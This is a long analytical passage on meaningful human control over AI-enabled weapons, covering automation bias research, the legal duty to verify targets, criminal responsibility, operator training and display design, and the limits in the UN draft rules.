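Soldiers are a better comparison because they do choose targets, but relying on them can also go badly wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a long firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He trusted his men and authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

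Ramos draws on this experience to argue that people should keep making lethal decisions in close combat. But elite human troops made the mistake, and he thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have prevented it. Unlike the sergeant, he had not only general trust in his men but also three reports about that place at that moment. He had weighed those reports, although all three turned out to be misleading.

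Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, gives another reason to treat people differently from machines. An operator who receives an order to kill usually knows something about the commander's background, training and biases, and can use this to judge whether to challenge the order. An opaque AI system gives the operator much less information for that judgment. This difference is smaller when the people involved don't serve together, as when a pilot gets coordinates from an unknown analyst. That pilot relies on an institution that trains analysts, hears complaints about them and punishes the dishonest ones. Armies could reduce the difference further by building similar institutions around weapons, with independent tests and penalties for makers who hide faults.

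The comparison with scouts shows that one person needn't re-examine everything, but not that a good record alone is enough. A sensible officer considers whether the scouts were right last month, but also wants to know what they can see now.

### Schwarz on the loss of moral judgement

Schwarz's objection is more radical and would apply even to a weapon with an excellent record. To make a moral decision, people need to understand the situation, have time to think and regard the decision as their own. She argues that AI weapons undermine all three. Operators slip into quick, automatic thinking, can't see how the software reached its conclusion and have to keep up with it. Over time they may lose the ability to make moral judgments, which she calls a "de-skilling of moral faculties".

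If she is right, a better record could make the problem worse, because the operator of a weapon that is nearly always right gets little practice in deciding anything. Better calibration wouldn't solve this, because an operator could know precisely how reliable a weapon is and still have forgotten how to think about whether to kill someone.

The experiments on over-reliance support the early steps of this argument. The last step is a plausible guess, since Schwarz offers no measurements of how operators' moral judgement changes over months or years. Manual skills fade with disuse, and moral judgement might too. But an operator who no longer has to study 200 obvious drones could also have more attention for the one difficult case.

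The argument also seems to apply to much of modern warfare, since pilots were firing at symbols on radar screens long before machine learning. Schwarz accepts that technology has long shaped soldiers' decisions and expects AI to make its influence much stronger. The difference is then one of degree, and she doesn't say how much influence is too much. She still values meaningful human control as a legal safeguard, but doubts that people can make morally meaningful decisions with these weapons.

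### The duty to verify a target

The legal question is narrower. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but lawyers widely regard this duty as customary law that binds all states. The protocol's definition of "attack" includes defensive fire, so the duty applies to the sergeant's gun.

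States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones, so the duty doesn't require certainty. A label from well-tested software can be part of verifying a target, much like a view through binoculars, and the record helps determine how much weight the label deserves. But a good record doesn't remove the duty to make further feasible checks. If the sergeant could glance at the camera and still have time to stop a drone, the glance was feasible, even though the label was probably right. The label may have been enough if nothing more was possible in nine seconds.

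It matters who set the time limit. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an army can't excuse a failure to take precautions by citing time pressure it created on purpose. The sergeant has only nine seconds because a drone is incoming, but B.'s army chose to allow 20 seconds for a man asleep at home.

A record can count against the people who rely on it. If the officers' account is accurate, Lavender's known error rate was a reason to check each man, so it's hard to see how it could justify dropping the requirement to check.

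The duty may also reach beyond the operator. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* observes that lawyers have focused on operators, particularly their time, knowledge and biases. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* argues that an army that uses AI in targeting must also take precautions to ensure that the system itself is accurate and reliable. On this view, compiling an honest record is part of verification, and an army that never looked for its weapon's errors would be in breach before an operator used it.

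The duty falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", a phrase the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* cites as one of the few places where this body of law evidently presumes a human decision-maker. The commander who switched on the gun fits that description, while an engineer who trained the software two years earlier doesn't fit it well. The sergeant is somewhere in between, because it isn't obvious that leaving the hold key alone counts as deciding upon an attack. Article 57 also requires attackers to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. Her hold key seems to be a way of doing that, but she won't notice that a target isn't military if she isn't looking.

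*Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* suggests a way to tell when reliance is reasonable. It discusses an international political declaration under which commanders must "exercise appropriate care". It reads this as a call for conscious decisions in each context, informed by the system's function, the user's training and knowledge of the target. By that standard, the sergeant could reasonably rely on the gun after noticing that an object resembled the earlier drones and that she had no time to examine it further. Relying on the gun from habit would not be reasonable, even if a conscious decision would have had the same result.

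### Who is criminally responsible

A failure to verify a target can violate Article 57 without anyone committing a war crime. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, imagines a drone that mistakes a civilian car for a military vehicle. Its operator, who trusts it too much, approves the attack or fails to veto it. Under the Statute of the International Criminal Court, the crime of attacking civilians requires intent and knowledge. The operator had neither, because they thought the car was military. An honest mistake of this kind is a defence even if it was unreasonable, though judges may doubt that a very unreasonable mistake was honest.

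Other courts and legal systems use lower standards. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness, which means seeing a risk and taking it anyway. Some national laws could punish negligence, which covers people who should have seen the risk but didn't. Under strict liability, the prosecutor wouldn't have to prove anything about the operator's state of mind. The outcome for two versions of the sergeant would depend heavily on which standard applied.

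| Standard | Sergeant who trusts the gun completely | Sergeant who suspects it fails at dusk but lets it fire |
|---|---|---|
| Intent and knowledge | Not guilty | Probably not guilty |
| Recklessness | Probably not guilty | Possibly guilty |
| Negligence | Possibly guilty | Possibly guilty |
| Strict liability | Guilty | Guilty |

Under recklessness, a sergeant who thought about the gun's weaknesses is more exposed to liability than one who never did, which gives operators an awkward incentive not to think about them. According to Coco, McFarland has proposed treating "wilful blindness" as knowledge, so that people who avoid finding out can also be held liable. The International Criminal Court has not adopted this reading in any case, and it would not clearly cover someone whose attention had faded.

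Prosecutors can't easily charge the commander instead. Commanders are responsible for crimes their subordinates commit, but on the usual view a weapon isn't a subordinate. If the sergeant lacked the necessary intent, she committed no crime for the commander to prevent. He could still be guilty of a crime himself, for example if the law that applied to him punishes recklessness and he ordered the gun switched on knowing that it misidentified helicopters.

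Coco suggests that lawmakers consider offences based on negligence or strict liability, with lighter sentences than for intentional crimes. Negligence fits complacency best. A court would compare the sergeant with a reasonable operator in her position, and might rightly acquit her if the army had taught her to rely on the gun and given her nine seconds. Under strict liability, the court would convict her anyway, while the people who designed her job went free. Coco hopes the threat of punishment would make operators more careful but acknowledges that the evidence is disputed.

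The state could pay compensation whether or not anyone was guilty. Amoroso and Tamburrini don't accept this as a replacement for trials, because only punishing individuals condemns an act as an international crime. The families of an air ambulance crew might also care about that condemnation, but they might care more about having the gun fixed.

### Fewer errors, real influence and fair accountability

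People who argue about whether relying on a good record counts as control are often answering different questions. One is whether the weapon and its operator together make fewer wrongful attacks than the alternatives would. Another is whether a person's judgement affects what the weapon hits. A third is whom it would be fair to blame.

A record, if it covers the right conditions, helps with the first question but says little about the second. To measure an operator's influence, let *a* be the share of wrong labels at which she presses hold and *b* the share of correct labels at which she does so. Her influence is then

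*a* − *b*

An operator who stops 80% of wrong shots and 5% of correct ones scores 0.75. An operator who never presses hold, always presses it, or decides by coin toss scores zero. The formula measures only the operator's influence. A commander who confined the gun to daylight would have a great deal of influence over what it hit, even if the operator had none.

A person's influence over an outcome also doesn't always match their blame for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, because they chose to toss it, even though their judgement had no effect on how it landed. Ramos, by contrast, had a great deal of influence over where his men fired and accepted responsibility, though it isn't clear that he did anything blameworthy.

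Suppose the army replaces the sergeant's gun with one that never mistakes a helicopter for a drone. She still has no influence, but the air ambulance lands safely and no one is to blame for anything. As long as the gun destroys only drones, it's hard to see what is missing. If the weapon killed people, Amoroso and Tamburrini would say that someone should have decided on each death, however accurate the weapon was.

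## Training and displays that keep operators checking

An army that wants the sergeant to check her gun's labels can change her training, her screen or the steps required before the gun fires. Which of these helps depends on why she would accept a wrong label. She may be complacent and never look at the evidence, or she may look and believe the label anyway. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe a third possibility, in which people look at the evidence without taking it in, and compare it to "looking-but-not-seeing".

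Opening a camera picture automatically does little to help a sergeant who sees only what she expects to see. Researchers have tried a few remedies in simulated combat. Most of the others come from process control, hospitals, office software and airports, so it's partly a guess how well they would work for weapon operators.

### Letting trainees see the system fail

Letting operators see a machine fail does much more to keep them checking it than warning them that it can. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 23 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and suggested a repair. The experimenters told all the students that the aid might fail. During training, one group saw it miss two out of ten faults, and the other saw it catch all ten.

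In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail. The second group had also checked more while everything seemed fine, opening about 19 readings a minute compared with 14. The groups were very small (18% is two people out of 11), but the difference is large.

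The difference between the groups had almost disappeared by the next fault the system missed, which 22% of the first group and 18% of the second overlooked. The first group seems to have learned from one failure in the test roughly what the second had learned in training. The sergeant, too, would probably start checking after her gun's first visible mistake, whatever her training, but in a simulator that mistake would not endanger anyone in a helicopter.

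The training didn't help students catch wrong diagnoses. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result, in which students who saw false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but didn't monitor the system any more closely when no alarm was showing. People seem to learn to doubt only the function they have seen fail. If the sergeant's instructors show her only drones that the gun failed to detect, she won't be any better prepared for a helicopter wrongly labeled hostile. The instructors therefore need examples of every kind of failure, but they can't include kinds that nobody has discovered.

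About a fifth of the students who followed the false diagnosis had opened all the readings they needed to prove it wrong, so opening more readings would not have prevented every error.

The students also took the test on the same day as the training, whereas the sergeant has had two months of correct labels since hers. If trust recovers from a failure as quickly as it did in the pasteurisation experiments, the effect of the training could fade within days. Regular refreshers would help, but a trainee who sees the gun fail in two engagements out of ten may think it fails that often and hold fire on real drones.

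### Expertise instead of button drills

Hawley, the psychologist who studied Patriot, wanted the Army to replace rote drills with training that makes crews experts in air defence. Puscas (2022) builds on his work in a study for UNIDIR, *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*. She says operators need longer training and an accurate picture of how the system works, including where it is weakest and how its behaviour changes with the environment. Otherwise they tend to carry over habits from equipment they used before.

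That picture may be hard to get. One expert told Puscas that engineers like to show where a system works best and have trouble being open about its weaknesses. The picture also goes out of date if the software keeps learning after delivery.

The best recent evidence that military education helps people reject wrong advice from an AI comes from West Point, the US Army's academy. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave 236 cadets the aircraft-identification test that Horowitz and Kahn had used in nine countries. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the original sample. The analysis covered the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the others about 18%, after adjustment for age, sex, skill at the task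 and background in AI.

The cadets were no better at accepting correct advice, which both groups rejected in about 45% of rounds by the study's measure. The researchers acknowledge that this measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer, but the result suggests that training against over-reliance won't automatically reduce under-reliance.

The researchers acknowledge that they can't prove the training caused the difference between cadets and the public. Cadets aren't a random sample of young people, fewer than half of those invited finished the survey, and the cadets took the test three years after the public did. A 12-minute survey also can't show how months with one dependable weapon affect a cadet's habits.

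Expertise in the task itself gives only partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
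|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced readers resisted bad suggestions about twice as well as the beginners but still got more than half of those cases wrong. Ten correct suggestions were apparently enough to gain their trust, although the experiment had no comparison group that saw early mistakes.

Laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias among professionals in general. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and not in four others. All four had experts doing work that resembled their own, while many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by hurrying. Soldiers are more like the experts, but so were the radiologists, who still showed the bias.

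*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. That seems too sweeping, since failure training did reduce missed faults in the spacecraft experiment. But the fact that 74% followed the false diagnosis is consistent with the review.

### Practice without the system

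Operators also need to know how to do the job by hand, or their checks will be of little use. In the first of their two experiments, Manzey and colleagues gave each engineering student one of three aids for the spacecraft task. The most automated aid carried out the whole repair once the student approved it. Only the students with that aid had trouble working manually after it failed.

A sergeant who has never identified aircraft without the software might not recognize a helicopter in a grainy picture. Practice without the software raises *d*, the chance that a check reveals the error, in the earlier formula for when a check is worthwhile (*pdL* > *C*). It may not make her check more often. The practice mainly takes hours of training, since a force can run it on recorded tracks and keep the gun in service.

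Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Lorenz and others that goes against the general pattern. People whose system would act by itself unless they vetoed it spent more time checking its diagnoses than people who carried out the repairs themselves, and they coped better when the system broke down. Perhaps people watch a machine more closely when it is about to act than when it only advises. But the veto group had a fixed interval for deciding, so the two groups weren't under the same time pressure.

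Training has limits. Puscas notes that some people stay vigilant better than others, but that error rates rise with time spent on repetitive supervision, even among well-selected and well-trained operators. Shorter shifts might therefore help the sergeant more than further training.

### Showing how reliable the system is now

Reliability displays are meant to correct an operator's trust in a system as she decides whether to rely on it. Researchers have tested them with a rifle-mounted version of Patriot's identification friend or foe (IFF) system. It sends a signal that transponders on friendly soldiers' helmets answer, and shows "unknown" if no reply comes.

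The chance that an "unknown" person is an enemy depends on how many friends and enemies are nearby, as with a silent aircraft over Iraq. Suppose that transponders fail one time in ten and that a soldier meets 100 people, each either a friend or an enemy.

| People the soldier meets | "Unknown" friends | "Unknown" enemies | Chance that an "unknown" is an enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 friends, 50 enemies | 5 | 50 | 91% |
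| 90 friends, 10 enemies | 9 | 10 | 53% |

The device works equally well in both places, but a soldier who learned what "unknown" meant in the first and read it the same way in the second would kill many friendly troops.

In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands had 24 people use a combat identification device in a simulation, varied its reliability and told half of them how reliable it was. Those who were told adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson then tested ways to display this information in *Beyond Identity* (2011). People relied on the device more appropriately when a single symbol showed both the target's identity and the device's reliability than when the two appeared separately. This makes sense, since a soldier who is aiming at someone may not look at a separate display.

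Live trials are harder to arrange. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, 12 American military police fired real rifles while wearing goggles that dimmed their vision, using an identification system that was right either 100% or 60% of the time. No force would issue a system that was right only 60% of the time, and the trial tested nothing in between, so it can't show what happens when a nearly perfect aid becomes slightly worse.

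People also have to take the number into account. In the West Point study, cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when they read that their adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when they read that it was still being tested. The civilians' rates were nearly the same in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). The cadets' response is more sensible, but a description of past testing doesn't show whether the tests covered the aircraft on the screen.

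Telling the sergeant that the gun is "99% reliable" would be almost useless, but "99% by day, untested at dusk" might save the helicopter. The army could print that on a card, but only if it had sorted the gun's record by conditions. Newer systems are meant to estimate their own reliability during use. Schulze, Gallant and colleagues are preparing to test one that learns experts' strategies for assessing threats at sea and estimates how reliable its own advice is. Their study of 35 people provides baseline results for comparison, so it doesn't yet show whether the estimates help.

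### Confidence scores and warnings about unfamiliar cases

A confidence score shows how strongly the software favours its answer. It can be high even for an object unlike anything in the training data, so some designers add a second score for how familiar the object is. A gun's screen might read "drone, 98%; familiarity, 11%". The 11% would matter more to the operator, because the 98% is less reliable when the object is unfamiliar.

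Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed both kinds of score to 418 people in Britain who judged an AI's verdicts on 15 pictures of skin lesions. The screen also marked the parts of each picture that had influenced the AI. The researchers introduced the system in five ways. The first used no examples, the second used confident examples, the third used unconfident examples, and the fourth used one of each. The fifth also showed that turning, blurring or brightening a picture could change the AI's verdict a great deal.

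Only the fifth introduction reliably brought people's trust in individual verdicts closer to the AI's actual performance. Experience over the 15 cases didn't help, perhaps because nobody told the participants which verdicts had been right. Everyone saw the familiarity score, so the study can't show how much the score itself contributed. Still, the findings suggest that ten minutes of watching the label change as an instructor dims the image might teach the sergeant more about how the system performs at dusk than 200 correct labels had.

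A designer could add an alarm that sounds when an object's familiarity is low, but operators tend to stop answering alarms that are usually false. Suppose 1,000 objects include ten of a kind the gun was never tested on. An alarm that catches nine of them and also goes off for 5% of the ordinary objects will sound about 59 times, and about 50 of those alarms will be false. At 20 seconds each, the operator can investigate all 59 in 20 minutes, whereas checking all 1,000 objects would take five and a half hours. The alarm is well worth having if she keeps answering it. If she learns that five in six alarms are false and silences them, she is worse off than she was without the alarm, because she may also take silence as a sign that all is well.

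Puscas describes a more ambitious interface that can display "I do not know" or ask for the operator's input. It would also monitor the operator for changes, and might stop if somebody else took her seat. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, argues that a validated model matters less than whether people and machine together can adapt when the environment changes. "I do not know" messages would be a first step toward such adaptation, but they depend on the software detecting its own uncertainty, so a helicopter that looks exactly like a drone on radar would trigger no warning.

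### Explanations

Having an AI give reasons improves safety less than people often expect. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research in which explanations made people more willing to accept recommendations, even wrong ones. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out independently. The recent paper *Who Does What?* cites a finding that explanations lead people to overestimate how accurate language models are.

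In medicine, *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found that users who disagreed with a model took longer to decide when it gave an explanation, and the extra thought may reduce over-reliance. But the paper warns that explanations can give a false impression of rigour and make serious errors harder to spot.

The condition about effort is probably the most useful part for weapons. An explanation such as "Hostile because speed and radar signature match" sounds convincing but gives the sergeant nothing she can check in nine seconds. A cropped camera picture beside the label lets her see the rotor. The picture is more useful because it is evidence about the object, not an explanation of the software's reasoning.

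Puscas thinks that displays showing what a system is doing in real time are arguably more valuable during an operation than explanations produced after the event. Those explanations can still help crews understand the weapon when they review an engagement. She also warns that every added panel makes the interface more complex, which can weaken control.

Designers can also leave out the recommendation. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. One aid showed whether the ice was on the wings or the tail, and another also displayed instructions for responding. When the aids were wrong, pilots performed worse with either one than with no aid, and worse still with the one that gave instructions. They followed it even though they could feel from the aircraft's motion that it was mistaken. For the sergeant, a screen that showed "small,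 slow, no transponder reply" might be safer than one that showed "hostile", though she would need more time to decide.

### Judging before the machine answers

If the operator commits to a judgment before she sees the system's label, the label can't influence that judgment. Psychologists call this and similar interruptions "cognitive forcing". In the research that *AI Watchdog* reviews, these interruptions reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, at least for single decisions.

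But in the missile experiment, participants also gave their own answer first, and when a robot disagreed, they dropped it more than half the time. Judging first seems to help much less if the operator can change her mind afterwards.

A stricter rule would make the gun hold fire whenever the sergeant's first answer differs from its label, until new evidence arrives. Suppose the gun mislabels one helicopter in 100 as a drone and the sergeant, judging alone, makes the same mistake with one in ten. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about one helicopter in 1,000, so the gun would fire at one in 1,000 under this rule. If she may revise her answer and accepts the gun's label in 58% of disagreements, as the laboratory participants did, the gun would fire at about six in 1,000. Poor light could cause both to make the same mistake, and then neither figure would hold.

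The strict rule also delays fire on some real drones. If the operator mistakes 5% of real drones for something else, the gun holds fire on 50 of every 1,000 until somebody resolves the disagreement. That delay might be unacceptable at a base under heavy attack.

Forcing steps don't always work. According to *AI Watchdog*, three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They did especially badly with participants who don't much enjoy thinking hard. *Who Does What?* cites work suggesting that forcing steps can even increase automation bias, and mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors.

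The wording of a checking step makes a difference. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans for writing tasks. Some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither. Identifying assumptions reduced over-reliance most and didn't add to mental effort. Doing both was no better and may have been worse. But participants found the what-if question more helpful, so an army that chose its procedures by asking crews which they liked could pick the less effective one.

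A good question to ask the sergeant would be "What is this label assuming?" One answer is that no friendly aircraft are flying, which she could check against the flight list. But if she were asked 200 times, she could easily start ticking the box without reading the question. Ghosh and colleagues tested the question on writers over a few tasks and did not test whether it works for a crew over a season.

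### A second source and a second person

An independent source helps when studying the radar longer would not correct the error. If an air ambulance's radar return looks like a drone's, the sergeant could study it for an hour and still be wrong, but one call to the control tower would tell her what it is. The source has to be independent of the gun's label. A wall map that displays the gun's own output as a red symbol only repeats the same evidence. The source also has to be working, and on the *Gettysburg* the transponder queries and data link both failed the crew.

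Requiring the source's agreement before firing affects the decision as well as the operator's attention, because the gun doesn't fire while she waits. The requirement therefore suits targets that don't have to be engaged immediately. People must also know what the added step does, and the Patriot units with launchers on standby in 2003 did not.

A second operator may add little protection if she doesn't check independently. Suppose each of two operators catches 80% of the gun's errors. If they work independently, only 4% get through. But if the second knows that the first has approved a label, she may catch only a quarter of the errors he missed, and 15% get through. Skitka found that pairs of students did no better than people working alone, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* also reports automation bias in teams.

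Both results concern people who share a display and a task. A force could instead seat the second operator elsewhere, show her the camera and the flight list without the gun's label, and let either person stop the shot. That is closer to having two checks, but it needs twice the staff, and two people with a stop key will delay more real engagements than one.

### Planted test cases

Airport screening software regularly inserts pictures of guns and bombs into the X-ray images of real bags. After the screener responds or fails to respond, the software reveals that the weapon was a test. This gives screeners something to find and lets supervisors see which screeners have stopped looking.

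The second use may be more valuable for weapons. A reliable gun makes too few mistakes for a force to tell whether operators are still checking, but the force can plant as many errors as it likes. If an operator catches 30 of 100 planted errors, her true detection rate is probably between 21% and 39%, a much narrower range than if she had caught three of ten real ones. Her ordinary work shows how often she stops correct shots, so the force could combine the two rates to calculate her influence over the gun, *a* − *b*.

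A base can't test its crews exactly as an airport tests its screeners. A bag can wait while the screener finds out that the bomb was fake, but a fake track on a live air-defence screen might distract the crew from a real missile or, after a software fault, draw a real shot. A false track has already led to the death of an American pilot. The force could suspend the tests during attacks, although crews might then learn that a busy screen never contains a test. It would be safer to insert the test cases into recorded tracks that operators review on a second console during quiet hours. That would test their skill, but the force probably wouldn't learn much about their attention on duty.

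Operators may also come to think of every strange label as a test. If a force plants ten errors for each real one, they will be right 10 times out of 11. This does no harm, because pressing hold is the correct response to both planted and real errors.

A related article in War on the Rocks, an American defence site, proposes monitoring operators' performance as well as the AI's. It cites cars that film drivers to make sure they watch the road, though it says video may not suit every military use. Puscas reports that air-traffic researchers have used eye movements to measure how hard a cluttered display makes people work, but that military use of such data is mostly exploratory. An eye tracker could show a commander that the sergeant never looked at the camera, but not whether she took in what was on it. The commander could check that by planting a helicopter in the image.

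### When the operator has minutes and when she has seconds

An operator who has several minutes to decide can use nearly all of these measures, and what matters most is which ones she'll keep using properly. If she has only seconds, she can use only what she has already learned or what is already in front of her.

| Measure | Where researchers or users have tried it | With minutes | With seconds |
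|---|---|---|---|
| Training with failures | Process-control simulator | Prompts a full check | Still useful, if she has practised that failure |
| Practice by hand | Process-control simulator | Makes checks more accurate | Useful if she can recognise the object at a glance |
| Reliability in current conditions | Simulated combat | Helps her decide how much to check | Useful if it is part of the target symbol |
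| Warning of an unfamiliar object | Medical images, as a score | Prompts a search for other evidence | Can prompt her to hold fire, but little more |
| Explanation | Medicine, general AI use | Useful if easy to check | Mostly a distraction |
| Judging first | Medicine, office work | Practical | Practical only with a clear picture |
| Independent source | Air defence at sea and on land | Probably the best check | Useful only if already on the screen |
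| Second person | Student pairs, ships' crews | Useful with separate evidence | Useful if already watching, with a stop key |
| Planted test cases | Airports | Show whether she checks | Show whether she can check in time |

When the targets are a list of men asleep at home, an army could require an independent source for each name and have a second officer judge the evidence without seeing the software's rating. A better display would not have given B. more than 20 seconds, because his commanders wanted more targets.

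The sergeant has nine seconds to check the target and press hold. Suppose she needs two to notice a new label, three to look at the picture, one to decide and one to press hold. That takes seven seconds, so she has time for one check but not for a phone call. The army should choose that check in advance and put it where she is already looking. Here, she would check the camera picture, shown beside a label that reads "untested at dusk". Her training should already have shown her the gun mistaking a helicopter for a drone. She would then have a fair chance of saving the air ambulance. If she had only four seconds, she would have almost no chance, however well the army had trained her.

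## Limits set before use, and the rules states have proposed

If a commander runs the sergeant's gun only in daylight, it will not fire on an air ambulance at dusk, even if she is not watching the camera. Limits like this cap the harm a weapon can do when people trust it too much. Governments have discussed such limits at the UN for years and have put several into draft rules, but in November 2026 they agreed only to work for two more years on a text that may never be binding.

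*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI and the ICRC, sorts ways of controlling these weapons into three groups. People can restrict the weapon itself, for example its types of target, area and running time. They can control its surroundings, for instance by closing the airspace or fencing off the ground. They can also supervise the weapon and step in, which is the only one of the three that needs an alert operator during the engagement.

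The UN's draft rules rely on many of the same measures. Diplomats wrote them in the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The group's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) lists limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements a weapon can carry out autonomously.

### Limits on targets, area, time and number

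Suppose that *λ* harmless aircraft an hour come within the gun's reach, that the gun fires by itself for *T* hours, and that it attacks a share *e* of the harmless aircraft it meets. If the operator stops nothing, the average number of wrong shots is

*λTe*

A good record is supposed to show that *e* is small, but limits help even if the record is misleading. If the gun attacked every harmless aircraft (*e* = 1), the average number of wrong shots would be only *λT*, and a cap of *K* engagements would limit wrong shots to at most *K*. The table uses invented traffic figures for one night.

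| Limits on the gun | Harmless aircraft an hour | Hours | Wrong shots if it attacks them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 12 | 24 on average |
| Fires only out to sea | 0.5 | 12 | 6 on average |
| Fires only out to sea, for two hours | 0.5 | 2 | 1 on average |
| The same, with at most three engagements | 0.5 | 2 | Just under 1 on average, never more than 3 |

None of this depends on the gun's record or the sergeant's attention, but the averages depend on the commander's estimate of the traffic. If that estimate is wrong, only the cap still holds.

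A limit on types of target can fail when the software misidentifies an object. Limiting the sergeant's gun to drones didn't protect the air ambulance, because the gun mistook it for a drone. A safer limit uses something the gun can measure without classifying the object, such as speed. If the gun could fire only at objects flying faster than any helicopter, it couldn't have fired at the air ambulance, but it couldn't have fired at slow drones either. Limits on area and time require a weapon to track only its location and the time, although an enemy can interfere with the location data by jamming satellite navigation.

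The ICRC welcomed the draft's elements in August in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). In its summary of the paper, the ICRC (2026) recommended adding a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly and a rule restricting the others to "military objectives by nature". A tank is military by nature. A house is not, but it can become a lawful target if, for example, fighters use it. The second rule would keep these weapons away from targets whose status can change while their appearance stays the same. The school in Minab was such a case, since even a machine that recognised the building perfectly could have been wrong about whether it was a lawful target.

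Limits also let real attackers through. If 50 drones arrive and the gun stops after three, 47 are left. The commander could instead allow ten engagements at a time and have the sergeant press a key to renew the permission, which she would do four times in that raid. But after two months of correct labels, she might press the key out of habit.

Making renewal depend on evidence would be better. For example, the gun could stop after 20 uninspected engagements and start again once a patrol had looked at the wreckage. During a heavy raid the commander might have to raise that number, but he would then be accepting a known amount of extra risk.

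The force also has to limit its guns as a group. Fifty guns with the same software and a cap of three each could fire 150 wrong shots before they all stopped. A rule that suspends every gun after the first confirmed mistake would prevent most of these, unless the mistakes all happened at once.

### Stopping a weapon after launch

Under the December draft, states should ensure that people can deactivate these weapons "in a timely manner", "and/or" that the weapons can destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. The "and/or" makes a big difference for drones like the later V2Us, which can't receive an order to stop but might comply with this clause if they destroyed themselves when their time limit expired.

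An order to stop is useful only if someone notices that something is wrong, but a timer works even if no one does. In the *Gettysburg* incident, nearly five minutes passed without a cease-fire order. In that time, a gun that fired every ten seconds could have attacked almost 30 objects.

A time limit also shrinks the area at risk from a drone that can roam in any direction. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone can reach any point within 50 kilometres in half an hour, an area of about 7,900 square kilometres. If it shuts down after ten minutes, a third of that time, the area falls to a ninth, about 870 square kilometres.

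Deactivating a weapon mostly prevents mistakes after the first. The sergeant's gun destroyed the air ambulance with one shot, so deactivating it afterward could not have saved the crew. A limit that kept the gun from firing at dusk would have saved them.

### New reviews after changes

Under the December draft, states should review any modification that has a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. This limits how long a force can rely on an older software version's record.

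But somebody has to decide whether a change is significant, and overall accuracy is a poor guide. Suppose an update changes the gun's label for one object in 500. If harmless aircraft also make up one object in 500, the update may have changed the label of every one of them, while overall accuracy moved by only 0.2 percentage points. The force would do better to treat any change to the classifier as significant until tests on harmless aircraft show otherwise.

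The clause also applies to changes in the weapon, but in the sergeant's case the light and the traffic changed, not the gun. To cover such cases, a force could make permission to use the gun expire whenever it moved to a new place, the season changed or the enemy brought in a new type of drone.

Some weapons might learn during use and begin to behave differently than they did in testing. Under the draft, states should ensure that a weapon can't significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. Otherwise, a gun that had hit 200 drones could gradually begin to classify a wider range of objects as drones.

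### Control across a weapon's life

The December draft calls for human judgement and control "across the lifecycle" of a weapon, including design, purchase and testing as well as use. The main argument for this is that the people involved earlier have much more time. The sergeant had nine seconds to consider whether the gun could recognise a helicopter at dusk. An engineer could have spent a week testing this, and the official who bought the gun could have withheld payment until the test was done.

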